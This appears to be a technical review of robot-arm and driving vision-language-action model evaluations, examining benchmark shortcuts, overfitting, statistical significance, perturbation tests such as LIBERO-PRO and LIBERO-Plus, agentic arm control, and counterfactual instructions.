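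The effect of removing an input from a trained model can be hard to interpret. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the camera image from a driving VLA. Its open-loop error on nuScenes rose by 7.1%, and its safety score in a closed-loop test fell by 14.6%, which suggests that closed-loop scoring is more sensitive to vision. But heavily blurring the image lowered the safety score by 31.5%, more than removing it did, and shuffling large blocks of the encoded image raised the score by 8%. The model also collided in 76.6% of scenarios with its camera intact, which left little room to measure what vision contributes.

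A model can detect something even when removing its camera images has only a small effect on its plans. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned driving distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In simulated scenes with an obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the planned paths hit the obstacle. Yet a simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal representation of the images. Guiding the planning step with the obstacle's exact position, without retraining the model, reduced the share of paths that hit it to 14.5%. The model could plan a stop, but its detection of the obstacle had too little influence on its speed.

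## An audit of five robot manipulation benchmarks

Most tests of robot-arm policies described so far examined one benchmark at a time. In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues applied the same checks to the five benchmarks that recent papers report most often. LIBERO is the most common, and the others are:

- CALVIN, in which an arm at a table has to carry out five instructions in a row.
- SimplerEnv, which recreates the setups of two real robots in simulation, so that researchers can test policies trained on recordings from the real ones.
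- RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks with computer-generated scenes and objects.
- RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 tasks for two arms, with random changes in background, lighting, table height and clutter.

The audit has four diagnostics. The first, shortcut solvability, tests whether a small model without language can match the best scores. The second, creeping overfitting, tests whether scores drop under newly drawn test conditions. The third, data-source dependence, tests whether a high score could come from training data recorded close to the test. The fourth, statistical significance, tests whether reported gains are larger than expected by chance.

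### A probe that looks up a task number

To test for shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues built a probe with about 90 million parameters. It combines the pretrained image encoder DINOv2 with a small network that outputs actions. It has no language encoder and no pretraining on large collections of robot data. In place of the instruction, it uses the task's number to look up a vector in a table. The vectors start out random, so they don't initially reflect similarities between instructions, such as two that both mention a bowl. Training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. LIBERO's rules allow this lookup because the benchmark draws its instructions from a fixed public list.

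The table compares the probe with the best published results, leaving out policies fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, since the probe only imitates demonstrations.

| Benchmark | Probe | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, in a held-out scene | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 4.78 of 5 tasks |
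| RoboTwin 2.0, plain scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 0.0% | 97.9% |

The probe scores far higher than the seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA even on Long, the probe's weakest LIBERO suite, where OpenVLA scores 53.7%. The Goal result is the most informative about language, because a task number works about as well there as a sentence for telling apart ten tasks in one scene.

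On CALVIN, the probe beats the widely cited RoboFlamingo (2.48 tasks) but trails the best policy by about one and a half tasks. Jiang and colleagues write in their discussion that the probe matches the state of the art on CALVIN, but in their own results it does not. The lookup also makes the benchmark easier than intended. CALVIN tests policies on held-out instructions, but the lookup gives the probe the same number for every phrasing of a task, so the probe never has to recognise a paraphrase.

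The probe did slightly worse on CALVIN when trained and tested in the same scene, completing 3.12 tasks. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to how CALVIN cuts its demonstrations into labelled segments. A segment labelled as lifting a block can begin with the gripper already above the block, so a probe given only the task number may never learn to approach it.

### How much the probe's scores can show

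The probe's LIBERO scores benefited from tuning and checkpoint selection. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate version for each suite, tried several learning rates, amounts of image augmentation and training lengths, and reported the best of several checkpoints (saved states of the network during training). They chose the checkpoint by its test score because LIBERO has no separate validation set. The final checkpoints score 98.2%, 99.4%, 94.8% and 88.0%, which lowers the average from 97.6% to 95.1%. Of these, only the Object score is within a percentage point of the best result.

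Jiang and colleagues respond that any submission can select checkpoints this way, so the flaw is in the benchmark. That is fair, and 95.1% is still a high score for a model that can't read. It is slightly above the 94.1% that *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* lists for π0, a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters. But because of the tuning, the probe's exact distance from the best result shouldn't carry much weight.

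The low scores on the other benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa and SimplerEnv, are harder to interpret because they show only that this probe failed, possibly for reasons unrelated to language. Jiang and colleagues take them to indicate that these benchmarks lack a shortcut of this kind, which is more than the scores can show.

On RoboCasa, they trained a separate probe for each of 24 tasks, using 50 human demonstrations per task. Each probe had only one task to do and needed no instruction, so their average of 18.8% must reflect some other difficulty, perhaps the variety of kitchens and objects. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,509 different object models in RoboCasa and 731 in RoboTwin 2.0, compared with 75 in LIBERO.

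On SimplerEnv, the probe did take the instruction as input, through a pretrained text encoder. It couldn't look up tasks by number because policies for this benchmark usually train on BridgeData V2, a large set of real-robot demonstrations whose instructions don't come from a short fixed list. The probe's score of zero shows that a small model trained on these recordings can fail completely in the simulator, but it doesn't show whether a policy could do well there while ignoring language.

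Direct evidence from RoboTwin 2.0 shows that the probe underestimates what a policy can do without language. *Compact Robot Policies* describes a policy with 49 million parameters, trained on the same numbers of plain and randomised demonstrations. After its developers removed the language encoder, the policy received neither an instruction nor a task number, but it still succeeded in 78.5% of episodes in plain scenes and 76.1% in randomised ones, about 17 points more than the audit's probe. Both rates are higher than the 72.8% that Jiang and colleagues list for X-VLA, a VLA with 900 million parameters, but well below the best results.

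The two small models differ in several ways. The compact policy compresses its visual features and generates actions by flow matching, one of the more expressive methods that Jiang and colleagues deliberately left out. So RoboTwin 2.0 does seem to require better vision and control than LIBERO, but it doesn't require a policy to understand instructions.

### New starting states for LIBERO

A benchmark's test states are a fixed sample from a range of conditions. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two forms of the creeping overfitting that Torralba and Efros warned about in computer vision. In sample overfitting, policies fit the particular test states. In distribution overfitting, they fit the range those states come from, which may be much narrower than the range the training data cover.

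Jiang and colleagues tested for sample overfitting on LIBERO by drawing new test states from the same range and running three policies for 10,000 episodes each. Success went from 97.8% to 97.2% for Spatial Forcing, from 97.3% to 97.6% for SimVLA, and from 97.6% to 97.4% for π0.5. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, so LIBERO's high scores are not due to one lucky set of test states. New instruction sequences on CALVIN also made little difference, changing the average by at most 0.11 tasks.

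In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, posted in August 2026, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues compared the target's starting region in each LIBERO task file with the 50 starting states that LIBERO supplies for the task. The Spatial, Goal and Long suites use their full regions. The Object suite declares squares five centimetres wide, but its targets' starting positions vary by at most 1.9 centimetres. In six of that suite's ten tasks, the target always starts at the same point, to the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

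They summarise this with the placement radius, the radius of the smallest circle that contains all of an object's starting positions. If $x(s)$ is the object's position in starting state $s$, then

$$R = \min_{c}\,\max_{s}\,\lVert x(s) - c \rVert$$

A program that always reaches for the best constant position $c$ is never more than $R$ from the target. The radius $R$ averages 0.30 centimetres in Object, compared with 1.48 in Goal, 2.15 in Spatial and 3.10 in Long. The targets in the ten Object tasks are also centred on only two places on the table, 22 centimetres apart, with five tasks at each.

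Allada and colleagues then tested whether a robot can exploit this. They wrote a lookup strategy for putting the alphabet soup in the basket. It receives no image or instruction, only the task number, which it uses to retrieve the average positions of the soup and the basket. It then passes these positions to a hand-written pick-and-place controller. The strategy succeeded in 25 of 30 episodes on LIBERO's own starting states, and in 10 of 30 when they drew the soup's position from the whole declared square.

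Allada and colleagues checked whether the new positions were simply harder to reach by giving the same controller the true positions at the start of each episode. It succeeded in all 30 episodes, so the lookup strategy had failed because it had the wrong position for the soup. Results on another Object task fit this explanation. Shifting the point that the arm reached for by one centimetre reduced its successes from ten out of ten to nine, a two-centimetre shift reduced them to five, and a four-centimetre shift left none.

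This experiment covers one task and one hand-written controller, and Allada and colleagues stress that they have not shown that any trained policy exploits the fixed positions. A controller with a learned component that predicts the positions also did worse after the change, falling from 19 successes to 13, but the difference could be due to chance or to unfamiliar inputs. The fixed positions can't fully explain the results of the audit's probe either, since it scores about 99% on Spatial and Goal, where the targets move.

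The redraw by Jiang and colleagues doesn't settle whether trained policies rely on these positions, because they report only totals for the four suites together. If their new states spread the Object targets over the full squares, all three policies coped well with the change. If the new states kept the targets at the same points, the redraw couldn't have exposed such reliance.

### Wider ranges on CALVIN and SimplerEnv

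Testing for distribution overfitting requires states from outside the benchmark's usual test range. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, which alter LIBERO's scenes and instructions, also go outside the range of the training data, so a failure on them may show weak generalisation rather than overfitting. Jiang and colleagues tried to keep their test states within the training range.

The most common version of CALVIN trains policies in three table scenes and tests them in a fourth. CALVIN's blocks can start anywhere within a certain range during training, but the standard test always puts them in the same places. Jiang and colleagues drew new block positions and rotations from the training range and kept everything else in the test the same, including the 1,000 sequences of five instructions.

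| Policy | Tasks completed, standard positions | Tasks completed, new positions | All five completed, standard positions | All five completed, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 70.9% | 45.9% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 43.1% | 29.6% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 20.9% | 14.5% |

These drops are too large to be noise. The 95% confidence interval for X-VLA's drop is 0.89 to 1.16 tasks. Although CALVIN's test scene is a held-out environment, its scores still overstated how well the policies handle the block positions they trained on.

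Jiang and colleagues note that scores dropped more for later policies, as would be expected if the field were slowly adapting to the test. But X-VLA also started from a higher score. As a share of the original score, the three drops are similar (25%, 23% and 21%), and the policies' ranking doesn't change.

The drops may also arise because the standard positions are easier than average, in which case even a policy that had not adapted to the test would do worse on the new ones. Allada and colleagues could rule this out for the soup by running a controller that knew the true positions. A similar control on CALVIN would show how much of the drop there comes from the new positions being harder.

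On SimplerEnv, Jiang and colleagues used a task in which the arm has to put a green block on a yellow one. They ran each of the standard test's 24 starting states 12 times to get a baseline, then made three separate changes: asking for the yellow block on the green one, raising the blocks on other blocks, and randomising the positions of the blocks and the arm. Each figure in the table comes from 288 episodes.

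| Condition | X-VLA | Dexbotic | InternVLA-M1 | CogACT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.7% | 44.8% | 25.3% | 20.8% |
| Reversed instruction | 53.1% | 47.6% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| Raised blocks | 31.3% | 27.4% | 20.8% | 22.2% |
| Random positions | 55.6% | 38.9% | 16.0% | 10.8% |

The two weaker policies did worse with the reversed instruction and the random positions, while the two stronger ones did much worse with raised blocks. Of the twelve drops, only those six have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. The intervals may be too narrow, because they treat repeated runs from the same starting state as independent.

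Jiang and colleagues suggest that the result for raised blocks comes from the benchmark's single fixed camera view, which makes height and depth hard to judge. A policy may therefore do best by treating every block as if it were on the table, and the standard test never penalises this.

Their argument requires the changed conditions to be about as common in the training data as the standard ones. They show this well for the reversed instruction. Of 53,192 demonstrations, 41 put green on yellow and 30 put yellow on green. For raised blocks, they report only how many demonstrations mention a block, a cube or a tower, which doesn't show how often the arm had to pick up a block that was on top of another. The largest drops came with raised blocks, where the evidence that the change is in-distribution is weakest, so they could partly reflect poor generalisation.

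### Training right beside the test

SimplerEnv doesn't restrict training data, and Jiang and colleagues showed that a developer can avoid the gap between real-robot recordings and the simulator. People read a high score as evidence that a policy can bridge this gap because developers usually train policies for the benchmark on real-robot recordings.

They wrote a script that performs the four WidowX tasks in the simulator, and recorded 120 successful demonstrations of each task. They recorded five demonstrations around each official starting state, moving the objects by up to 2.5 millimetres and rotating them by up to 15 degrees. They then trained a separate policy for each task, with 22 million parameters and no pretraining on robot data.

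Together, these policies succeeded in 91 of the 96 official episodes, or 94.8%. X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and broad pretraining on real and simulated robots, has a published score of 92 out of 96, or 95.8%. The audit's probe, a larger model of similar design, scored zero after training on the real recordings.

Jiang and colleagues adjusted the script until it led to a high score, so they don't claim that 94.8% is a fair estimate of how good their small policies are, or that these policies are better than X-VLA. The experiment shows only that a policy can score this high without any ability to generalise from real recordings. It doesn't suggest that X-VLA did so. The other four benchmarks don't have this problem, because their training data cover, or nearly cover, the test conditions.

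X-VLA's published score is also hard to compare with the audit's own baseline. X-VLA failed only four episodes across all tasks, so it must have stacked the blocks in at least 20 of 24 episodes (83%). When Jiang and colleagues reran it with the standard limit of 60 steps, its success rate on block stacking was 59.7%. They explain that several published scores come from tests with longer limits.

### Gains too small to prove

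Papers usually report only a policy's average success rate, which often isn't enough to tell whether the policy is really better than its predecessor. For example, the previous best policy might succeed in 490 of a LIBERO suite's 500 episodes, and a new one in 495. The improvement would be significant at the 5% level if the new policy succeeded wherever the old one did and in five more episodes, but not if it succeeded in all ten episodes that the old one failed and failed in five others.

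Jiang and colleagues worked out which gains are significant under every possible pattern of outcomes. In this example, a new policy needs at least seven more successes to guarantee significance, and a gain of one or two can never be significant. Only 19.8% of claimed records on LIBERO pass this strict test, compared with 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the other gains may be real, but the published averages aren't enough to show it. The benchmarks differ partly because fewer papers report results on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, so the scores there are further apart.

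LIBERO's scores are now very close. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six open models and found average success rates between 96.5% and 98.1%. Differences of this size can depend on hardware. When Jiang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO with a different processor and kept everything else the same, the simulation diverged in all ten tasks they compared, and in five of them the policy received different images and took different actions. In one episode, a tiny numerical difference at the start affected the camera images by step 54 and the success signal by step 88.

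### What Jiang and colleagues conclude

Jiang and colleagues argue that a high score is not by itself evidence of the ability being tested if the benchmark has a shortcut or depends on the source of the training data. They consider overfitting and weak significance less serious, since these only make a reported result less convincing. They still find all five benchmarks useful for debugging and for comparing a policy with its own earlier versions.

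The audit is meant to change what reviewers expect. Researchers could cite it to justify reporting results on a stronger benchmark instead of LIBERO, and reviewers could cite it when a paper presents a small gain as progress. For new benchmarks, the audit recommends much more variety in objects and scenes, an official minimum for the gain that counts as progress, and the release of each policy's result on every episode.

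The evidence on overfitting comes from only three policies on LIBERO, three on CALVIN and four on SimplerEnv. Most developers don't release both their trained model and the script that produced their published score, so Jiang and colleagues couldn't rerun more. They acknowledge that a better test would be to train many policies on the same demonstrations and compare their ranking on a benchmark with their ranking on representative real-world tasks. They consider this impractical because retraining every policy would cost too much and the field has no agreed set of representative tasks.

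The compact policy's success on RoboTwin 2.0 shows that more variety alone would not ensure that a benchmark tests language understanding. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) addresses this with RoboTwin-IF, a benchmark that uses RoboTwin's objects but makes several tasks possible from every starting state, so that a policy can't infer the task from what it sees.

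## Moving objects and altering scenes at test time

In a perturbation test, researchers change one factor of a task, such as where an object stands, and measure how much a policy's success rate falls. The changed task has to remain feasible, or every policy would fail it. When Jiang and colleagues drew new LIBERO test states from the usual range, scores hardly changed. The benchmarks LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus go well outside that range, and many of the same policies fail most of the time on them.

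### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues change LIBERO's tasks in five ways:

- Objects get a different colour, texture or size.
- Objects start in different places.
- A paraphrase replaces the instruction.
- The task itself changes, with a new target object or action taken from the training data.
- The background or lighting changes.

*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) combines these changes freely, except for the new tasks, which could become impossible if the scene changed as well. Not every change is limited to one factor. The object change affects only an object's shape in some tasks, but in others it substitutes a different kind of object or swaps two objects' positions.

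Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. They report standard LIBERO scores above 90% for all three, although Jiang and colleagues list OpenVLA scores that average only 76.5%. When objects moved or the task changed, success fell to nearly zero in most cases. π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of Goal episodes with moved objects, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none. π0.5 also had the best score on the benchmark's leaderboard when *RageVLA* (2026) reviewed it, averaging only 11% across the position and task changes.

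In one example, Zhou and colleagues removed the target object, salad dressing, from the scene. The arm still reached for the dressing's usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. So the arm didn't need to see the dressing to start the movement. But neither task could be completed, and LIBERO's demonstrations never show what to do when the target is missing, so even a policy that looks for its target might behave oddly.

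Moving the target is a fairer test because the task is still solvable. Success collapsed for OpenVLA and π0 once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5 still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units. The arm tended to go to the old position. Researchers have also studied this behavior by blocking pathways inside policies.

### Why small displacements hardly matter

If Zhou and colleagues use the units of LIBERO's task files, 0.2 units is about 20 centimetres. In LIBERO's own test states, targets typically stay within a few centimetres of their usual places. Jiang and colleagues drew their new states from the same generator, so their targets would have stayed about as close.

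Allada and colleagues showed with a hand-written controller that a gripper tolerates errors of about a centimetre. A policy that goes to the usual position and makes small corrections on the way can therefore pass the redrawn test. If the object were 20 centimetres from its usual position, the policy would close its gripper on empty table unless it could find the object where the demonstrations never put it.

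The two results are therefore compatible: high scores hold up near the trained positions, but not far from them.

### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors. It first tests ten policies, and the table gives the average fall in success calculated from those results.

| Factor | What changes | Average fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The main camera moves away, circles the scene or tilts | 62 |
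| Robot start | The arm's joints start at different angles | 60 |
| Noise | Blur, jitter and other distortions affect the images | 40 |
| Layout | Unfamiliar objects appear or the target moves | 30 |
| Lighting | The colour, direction, highlights or shadows change | 30 |
| Language | A language model rewrites the instruction | 25 |
| Background | The room or table has a new texture | 23 |

In the worst cases, π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started differently. UniVLA fell from 95.2% to 4.3% when the camera moved. Fei and colleagues call such changes modest, but their camera can move to twice its original distance or swing up to 75 degrees around the scene, which few people would call small for a policy that has seen only one viewpoint.

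A second camera on the robot's wrist helps a policy cope much better when the main camera is moved. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of episodes with a moved main camera, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. Three policies succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes even when the main camera's image was black. A policy that withstands a change in the main view may therefore be relying on the wrist camera.

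Fei and colleagues split the layout changes into two kinds. Adding unfamiliar objects had little effect on half of the policies, but moving the target had a large effect. This agrees with the results from LIBERO-PRO.

They also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate without either change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure of how the two interact simplifies to

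$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

Suppose the policy always succeeds in the original scene, succeeds 60% of the time after one change and 50% after the other. If each change reduces success by the same proportion whether or not the other is present, the policy succeeds 30% of the time with both, and $\Delta$ is zero. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials per condition and found that $\Delta$ was consistently negative, so pairs of changes reduced success more than their separate effects predict. A real room usually differs from the training scene in several ways at once, so tests that change one factor at a time may make a policy look more robust than it is.

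Fei and colleagues used what they learned from these tests to build the final benchmark, which has 10,030 test instances. They sorted the instances into five difficulty levels based on how well four policies did on them.

### When a small fall is a bad sign

Rewording the instructions lowered scores by an average of 25 points, the second-smallest drop in the table, and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points. A small drop could mean that a policy understands paraphrases or that it ignores its instructions, since new wording doesn't affect a policy that ignores them. The score is informative only alongside a test in which ignoring the instruction would lower the score.

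Fei and colleagues first gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success on the Object suite stayed about the same. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and success fell almost to zero. The arm usually carried out the original task, so good language understanding can't explain the small fall on those tasks.

However, their conclusion that the models tend to ignore language completely is too strong, because π0 lost 33 points when the instructions were reworded. Fei and colleagues also report that an empty instruction caused a large drop only on the Long suite. That is hard to reconcile with Xie and Alanwar's results, in which their version of OpenVLA-OFT usually failed on Goal without a readable instruction.

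### Scores by factor in late 2026

Newer policies do better on LIBERO-Plus, but the gains are uneven. The table compares OpenVLA-OFT with two policies from October 2026. One is FlowMem, which is designed to reuse internal computations from earlier successful episodes (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*). The other is the model that *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluates. None of the three trained on LIBERO-Plus data.

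| Factor | OpenVLA-OFT | FlowMem | *RoboSeed* model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 56.4% | 88.4% | 65.7% |
| Robot start | 31.9% | 36.6% | 60.8% |
| Noise | 75.8% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| Layout | 74.2% | 71.2% | 79.1% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 90.2% | 94.9% |
| Language | 79.5% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Background | 93.3% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| All instances | 69.6% | 77.3% | 80.0% |

Many policies remain weakest when the camera or the robot's starting position changes. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, six open models average 58.3% with a changed camera and 60.4% with a changed starting position. The most robust, OpenPI, averages 85.3% across six factors, although several of the others beat it on standard LIBERO.

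Not every policy has these weaknesses. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports scores of 77.2% for changes to the camera and 68.4% for changes to the robot's starting state, but only 53.5% for lighting and 55.6% for backgrounds. Its overall score of 69.2% is almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's, even though the two policies have very different weaknesses.

*ΔWAM* (2026) reports a higher total of 87.8%, with 96.2% for robot starts, 60.9% for the camera and 58.4% for layout. But with the usual number of test instances per factor, which *RoboSeed* lists, these scores allow a total of at most 83.4%, even if the policy never failed under noise. The 87.8% may therefore come from a different mix of instances.

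### Memorisation or weak generalisation

Zhou and colleagues attribute the falls to memorisation. They argue that policies replay movements from the demonstrations and make little use of the scene or the instruction. Jiang and colleagues object that the changed inputs lie outside the training data, so a fall may only show weak generalisation. A policy might use its camera to find an object within the area where the object appeared in training, but fail to find it 20 centimetres outside that area.

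Both sides can agree that a high LIBERO score is poor evidence that a policy can handle moved objects, but they disagree about what the policy has learned. The size of the drop in score isn't enough to resolve this, and where the arm goes is more informative. An arm that repeatedly returns to an object's old position has learned something specific about that position, whereas general confusion would produce more varied errors. This behaviour is the best evidence for memorisation, though Zhou and colleagues describe it without reporting how often it occurs.

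Other results suggest that policies can do more than replay movements. *Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point* (2026) adds an input to the action-generating part of π0.5, a 3D point that marks the relevant place in the scene. Compared with an ordinary π0.5 trained on the same data, success rose from 47.0% to 72.2% with moved objects and from 37.3% to 75.9% with changed tasks. The ordinary π0.5 apparently had trouble extracting the location from its images or passing it on to the arm. But the modified version was also trained with the point, so it may have learned different movements as well.

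Narrow training data seem to explain much of the failure, at least for camera and object positions, since more varied data help. After Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed robot start. *RageVLA* varies the data further, placing every object and fixture at a random position and paraphrasing every instruction. Its policy has only 0.21 billion parameters but achieves the best LIBERO-PRO results among VLAs, and its success rate falls far more slowly than π0.5's as objects are moved further.

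Such training also changes what the test measures. None of *RageVLA*'s training layouts come from LIBERO-PRO, but the policy was trained with moved objects. Its success shows that it can handle them, but not that it learned to do so from demonstrations in which objects hardly moved.

Success can also fall because the changed scene is harder. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, trained three policies on equal numbers of clean and cluttered scenes with varied object positions. Success was still 9 to 13 percentage points lower in cluttered test scenes than in clean ones, for example 61% instead of 70% for π0.5. The training data covered the same amounts of clutter as the test scenes, so unfamiliarity with clutter can't be the main reason. A crowded table leaves the robot less room to move and has more objects it can confuse with the target.

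### A general AI model controls the arm

A system that has never seen a LIBERO demonstration is a useful control because it can't have memorised one. If it succeeds on the changed tasks, they are feasible, so fine-tuned policies that fail on them aren't failing because the test is impossible. *MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a GPT-6 agent in this way on a different benchmark.

Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, provide such a result for LIBERO-PRO. Their system, AMP1, comes from Apple and lets a general AI model control the arm directly:

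1. The model reads the instruction and writes Python code to look through the cameras and measure the objects.
2. It chooses a series of positions for the gripper, with a time for each.
3. The software converts these into joint movements, and refuses any that are out of reach or too fast.
4. The model looks at the result and decides what to do next.

AMP1 has no ready-made function for grasping or placing, and it gets no demonstrations or practice attempts.

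The agent AMP1 was tested on 30 tasks from the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, with either the object positions swapped or the instruction changed to name a different object. Over 3,000 episodes, AMP1 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a fine-tuned π0.5. HarnessPAI, another agent, reached 96.5%, but its developers had improved its program using some of the evaluation seeds.

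Nearly all of these tasks are therefore feasible, and the best agents are close to saturating this part of LIBERO-PRO. The low scores of fine-tuned policies reflect the policies' own limits, but the comparison can't show whether those limits come from memorisation. CaP-Agent0, another general-model agent not trained on the benchmark, scored only 18.2%, less than π0.5. It had no demonstrations to memorise, so a low score on LIBERO-PRO can have causes other than memorisation.

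AMP1 also had the advantage of exact depth measurements and camera positions, which VLAs typically don't use, and of up to 8,000 control steps per episode, more than 25 times the standard LIBERO limit on these suites. On another benchmark, RoboLab-120, Bagherieh and colleagues removed depth, camera positions and the tools built on them. Success fell only from 82.8% to 75.8% with Claude Opus 5.5, but from 51.6% to 10.7% with the smaller Haiku 5.5. A strong model can evidently make up for the missing measurements, at least on that benchmark.

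They then compared AMP1 with two trained policies on real robot arms. The twelve tasks included packing cans into a bin, nesting cups and putting away every tool except the hammer.

| System | Successes in 108 trials | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 with Opus 5.5 | 104 | 280 seconds |
| FLUX 3 Action | 49 | 44 seconds |
| π0.5 | 30 | 62 seconds |

The trained policies often picked up the wrong object, sometimes even the hammer. AMP1 could restart the arm after a collision stopped it, whereas a stop ended the trial for the other two. Without that ability, AMP1 succeeded in 94 trials. This is the fairer comparison, and AMP1's success rate was still about twice that of FLUX 3 Action. However, AMP1 is much slower. It spent 211 of its 280 seconds reasoning, which didn't count toward the five-minute limit. The simulated tests also paused while it reasoned, so neither result shows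 that it could cope with a scene that keeps moving.

### Faulty success checks and objects that don't fit the gripper

In most of its failures on LIBERO-PRO's Goal suite, AMP1 ended the episode after judging the task complete. Bagherieh and colleagues point out that the success check depends on details the instructions don't specify, such as how wide to pull a drawer or where the front of the stove is. People who reviewed the failed episodes found AMP1's interpretations reasonable. A fine-tuned policy has an advantage because every demonstration it learned from ends in a state that passes the check, so it can learn how far to open the drawer without any general understanding of the instruction.

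Bagherieh and colleagues examined failures on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 tasks. AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 85.6% of 1,200 episodes, compared with 49.2% for the best VLA on the leaderboard. They traced 121 of its 173 failures to the benchmark. In 77 of those episodes, the gripper couldn't hold the object in a standard grasp. For example, the gripper opens to 85 millimetres, but one coffee can is 102 millimetres wide. In the other 44, the success check rejected a result that satisfied the instruction. In one task, the instruction is to put cartons on a box, but the check requires them to be inside the box, which is closed. AMP1 put both cartons on top in every attempt, and all of these attempts were scored as failures.

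Counting those 44 episodes as successes would raise the score to 89.3%. The case for excusing the other 77 is weaker, because they were difficult but often not impossible. AMP1 still succeeded in 41% of its attempts at the affected tasks by finding other ways to hold the objects, such as putting a finger through the hole of a bagel.

The review also covered only failed episodes, so it would have missed any wrong results that a faulty check accepted. Other policies face the same checks and objects, so their scores may also be too low, though a policy that usually picks up the wrong object would seldom get far enough for a faulty check to matter.

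## Changing the instruction while the scene stays the same

A policy that fails after researchers move an object may have ignored the instruction or failed to find the object. Researchers can test more directly whether the policy uses the instruction by leaving every object where it was in training and asking for something else.

Suppose every demonstration in a scene puts the alphabet soup in the basket. A policy that finds whatever object is named in the instruction and one that always delivers the soup both pass the standard test. If someone asks for the tomato sauce instead, only the first policy delivers it. This request is a counterfactual instruction, one that is feasible but differs from the instruction paired with the scene in training.

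The test measures how often a policy does the new task and how often it does the old one. The second rate helps to explain failures, because a policy that failed only due to unfamiliar wording would often do neither task.

### Running LIBERO policies without an instruction

Before they tried new instructions, Fang and colleagues ran the released LIBERO versions of three VLAs with no instruction at all.

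| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | Yes | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| π0.5 | No | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |
| π0 | Yes | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 94.2% |
| π0 | No | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |

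OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 score about 10% on LIBERO's Goal suite and much higher on the other suites. The low Goal score is expected from the redundancy argument, since the suite's ten tasks share a scene. The pattern also appears in RoboCasa, where Lian and colleagues trained a model without language that averaged 44.6% on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same design with language.

π0 clearly does not keep high performance without language, although Fang and colleagues write that all three VLAs do. Its low score may only mean that an empty instruction is unfamiliar, so it doesn't prove that π0 normally uses the instruction to choose a task. Counterfactual instructions reduce this problem because they are ordinary sentences.

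### LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks in four suites, and each policy attempts each task 50 times:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only part of the background in training.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the usual one.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) asks for tasks with several steps and new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) asks for objects that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

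Fang and colleagues record whether the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, which they call grounding, and whether the robot completes the task. They record the same two things for the scene's original task. The table shows averages over the four suites.

| Policy | Touches the named object | Completes the new task | Touches the original object | Completes the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
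| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
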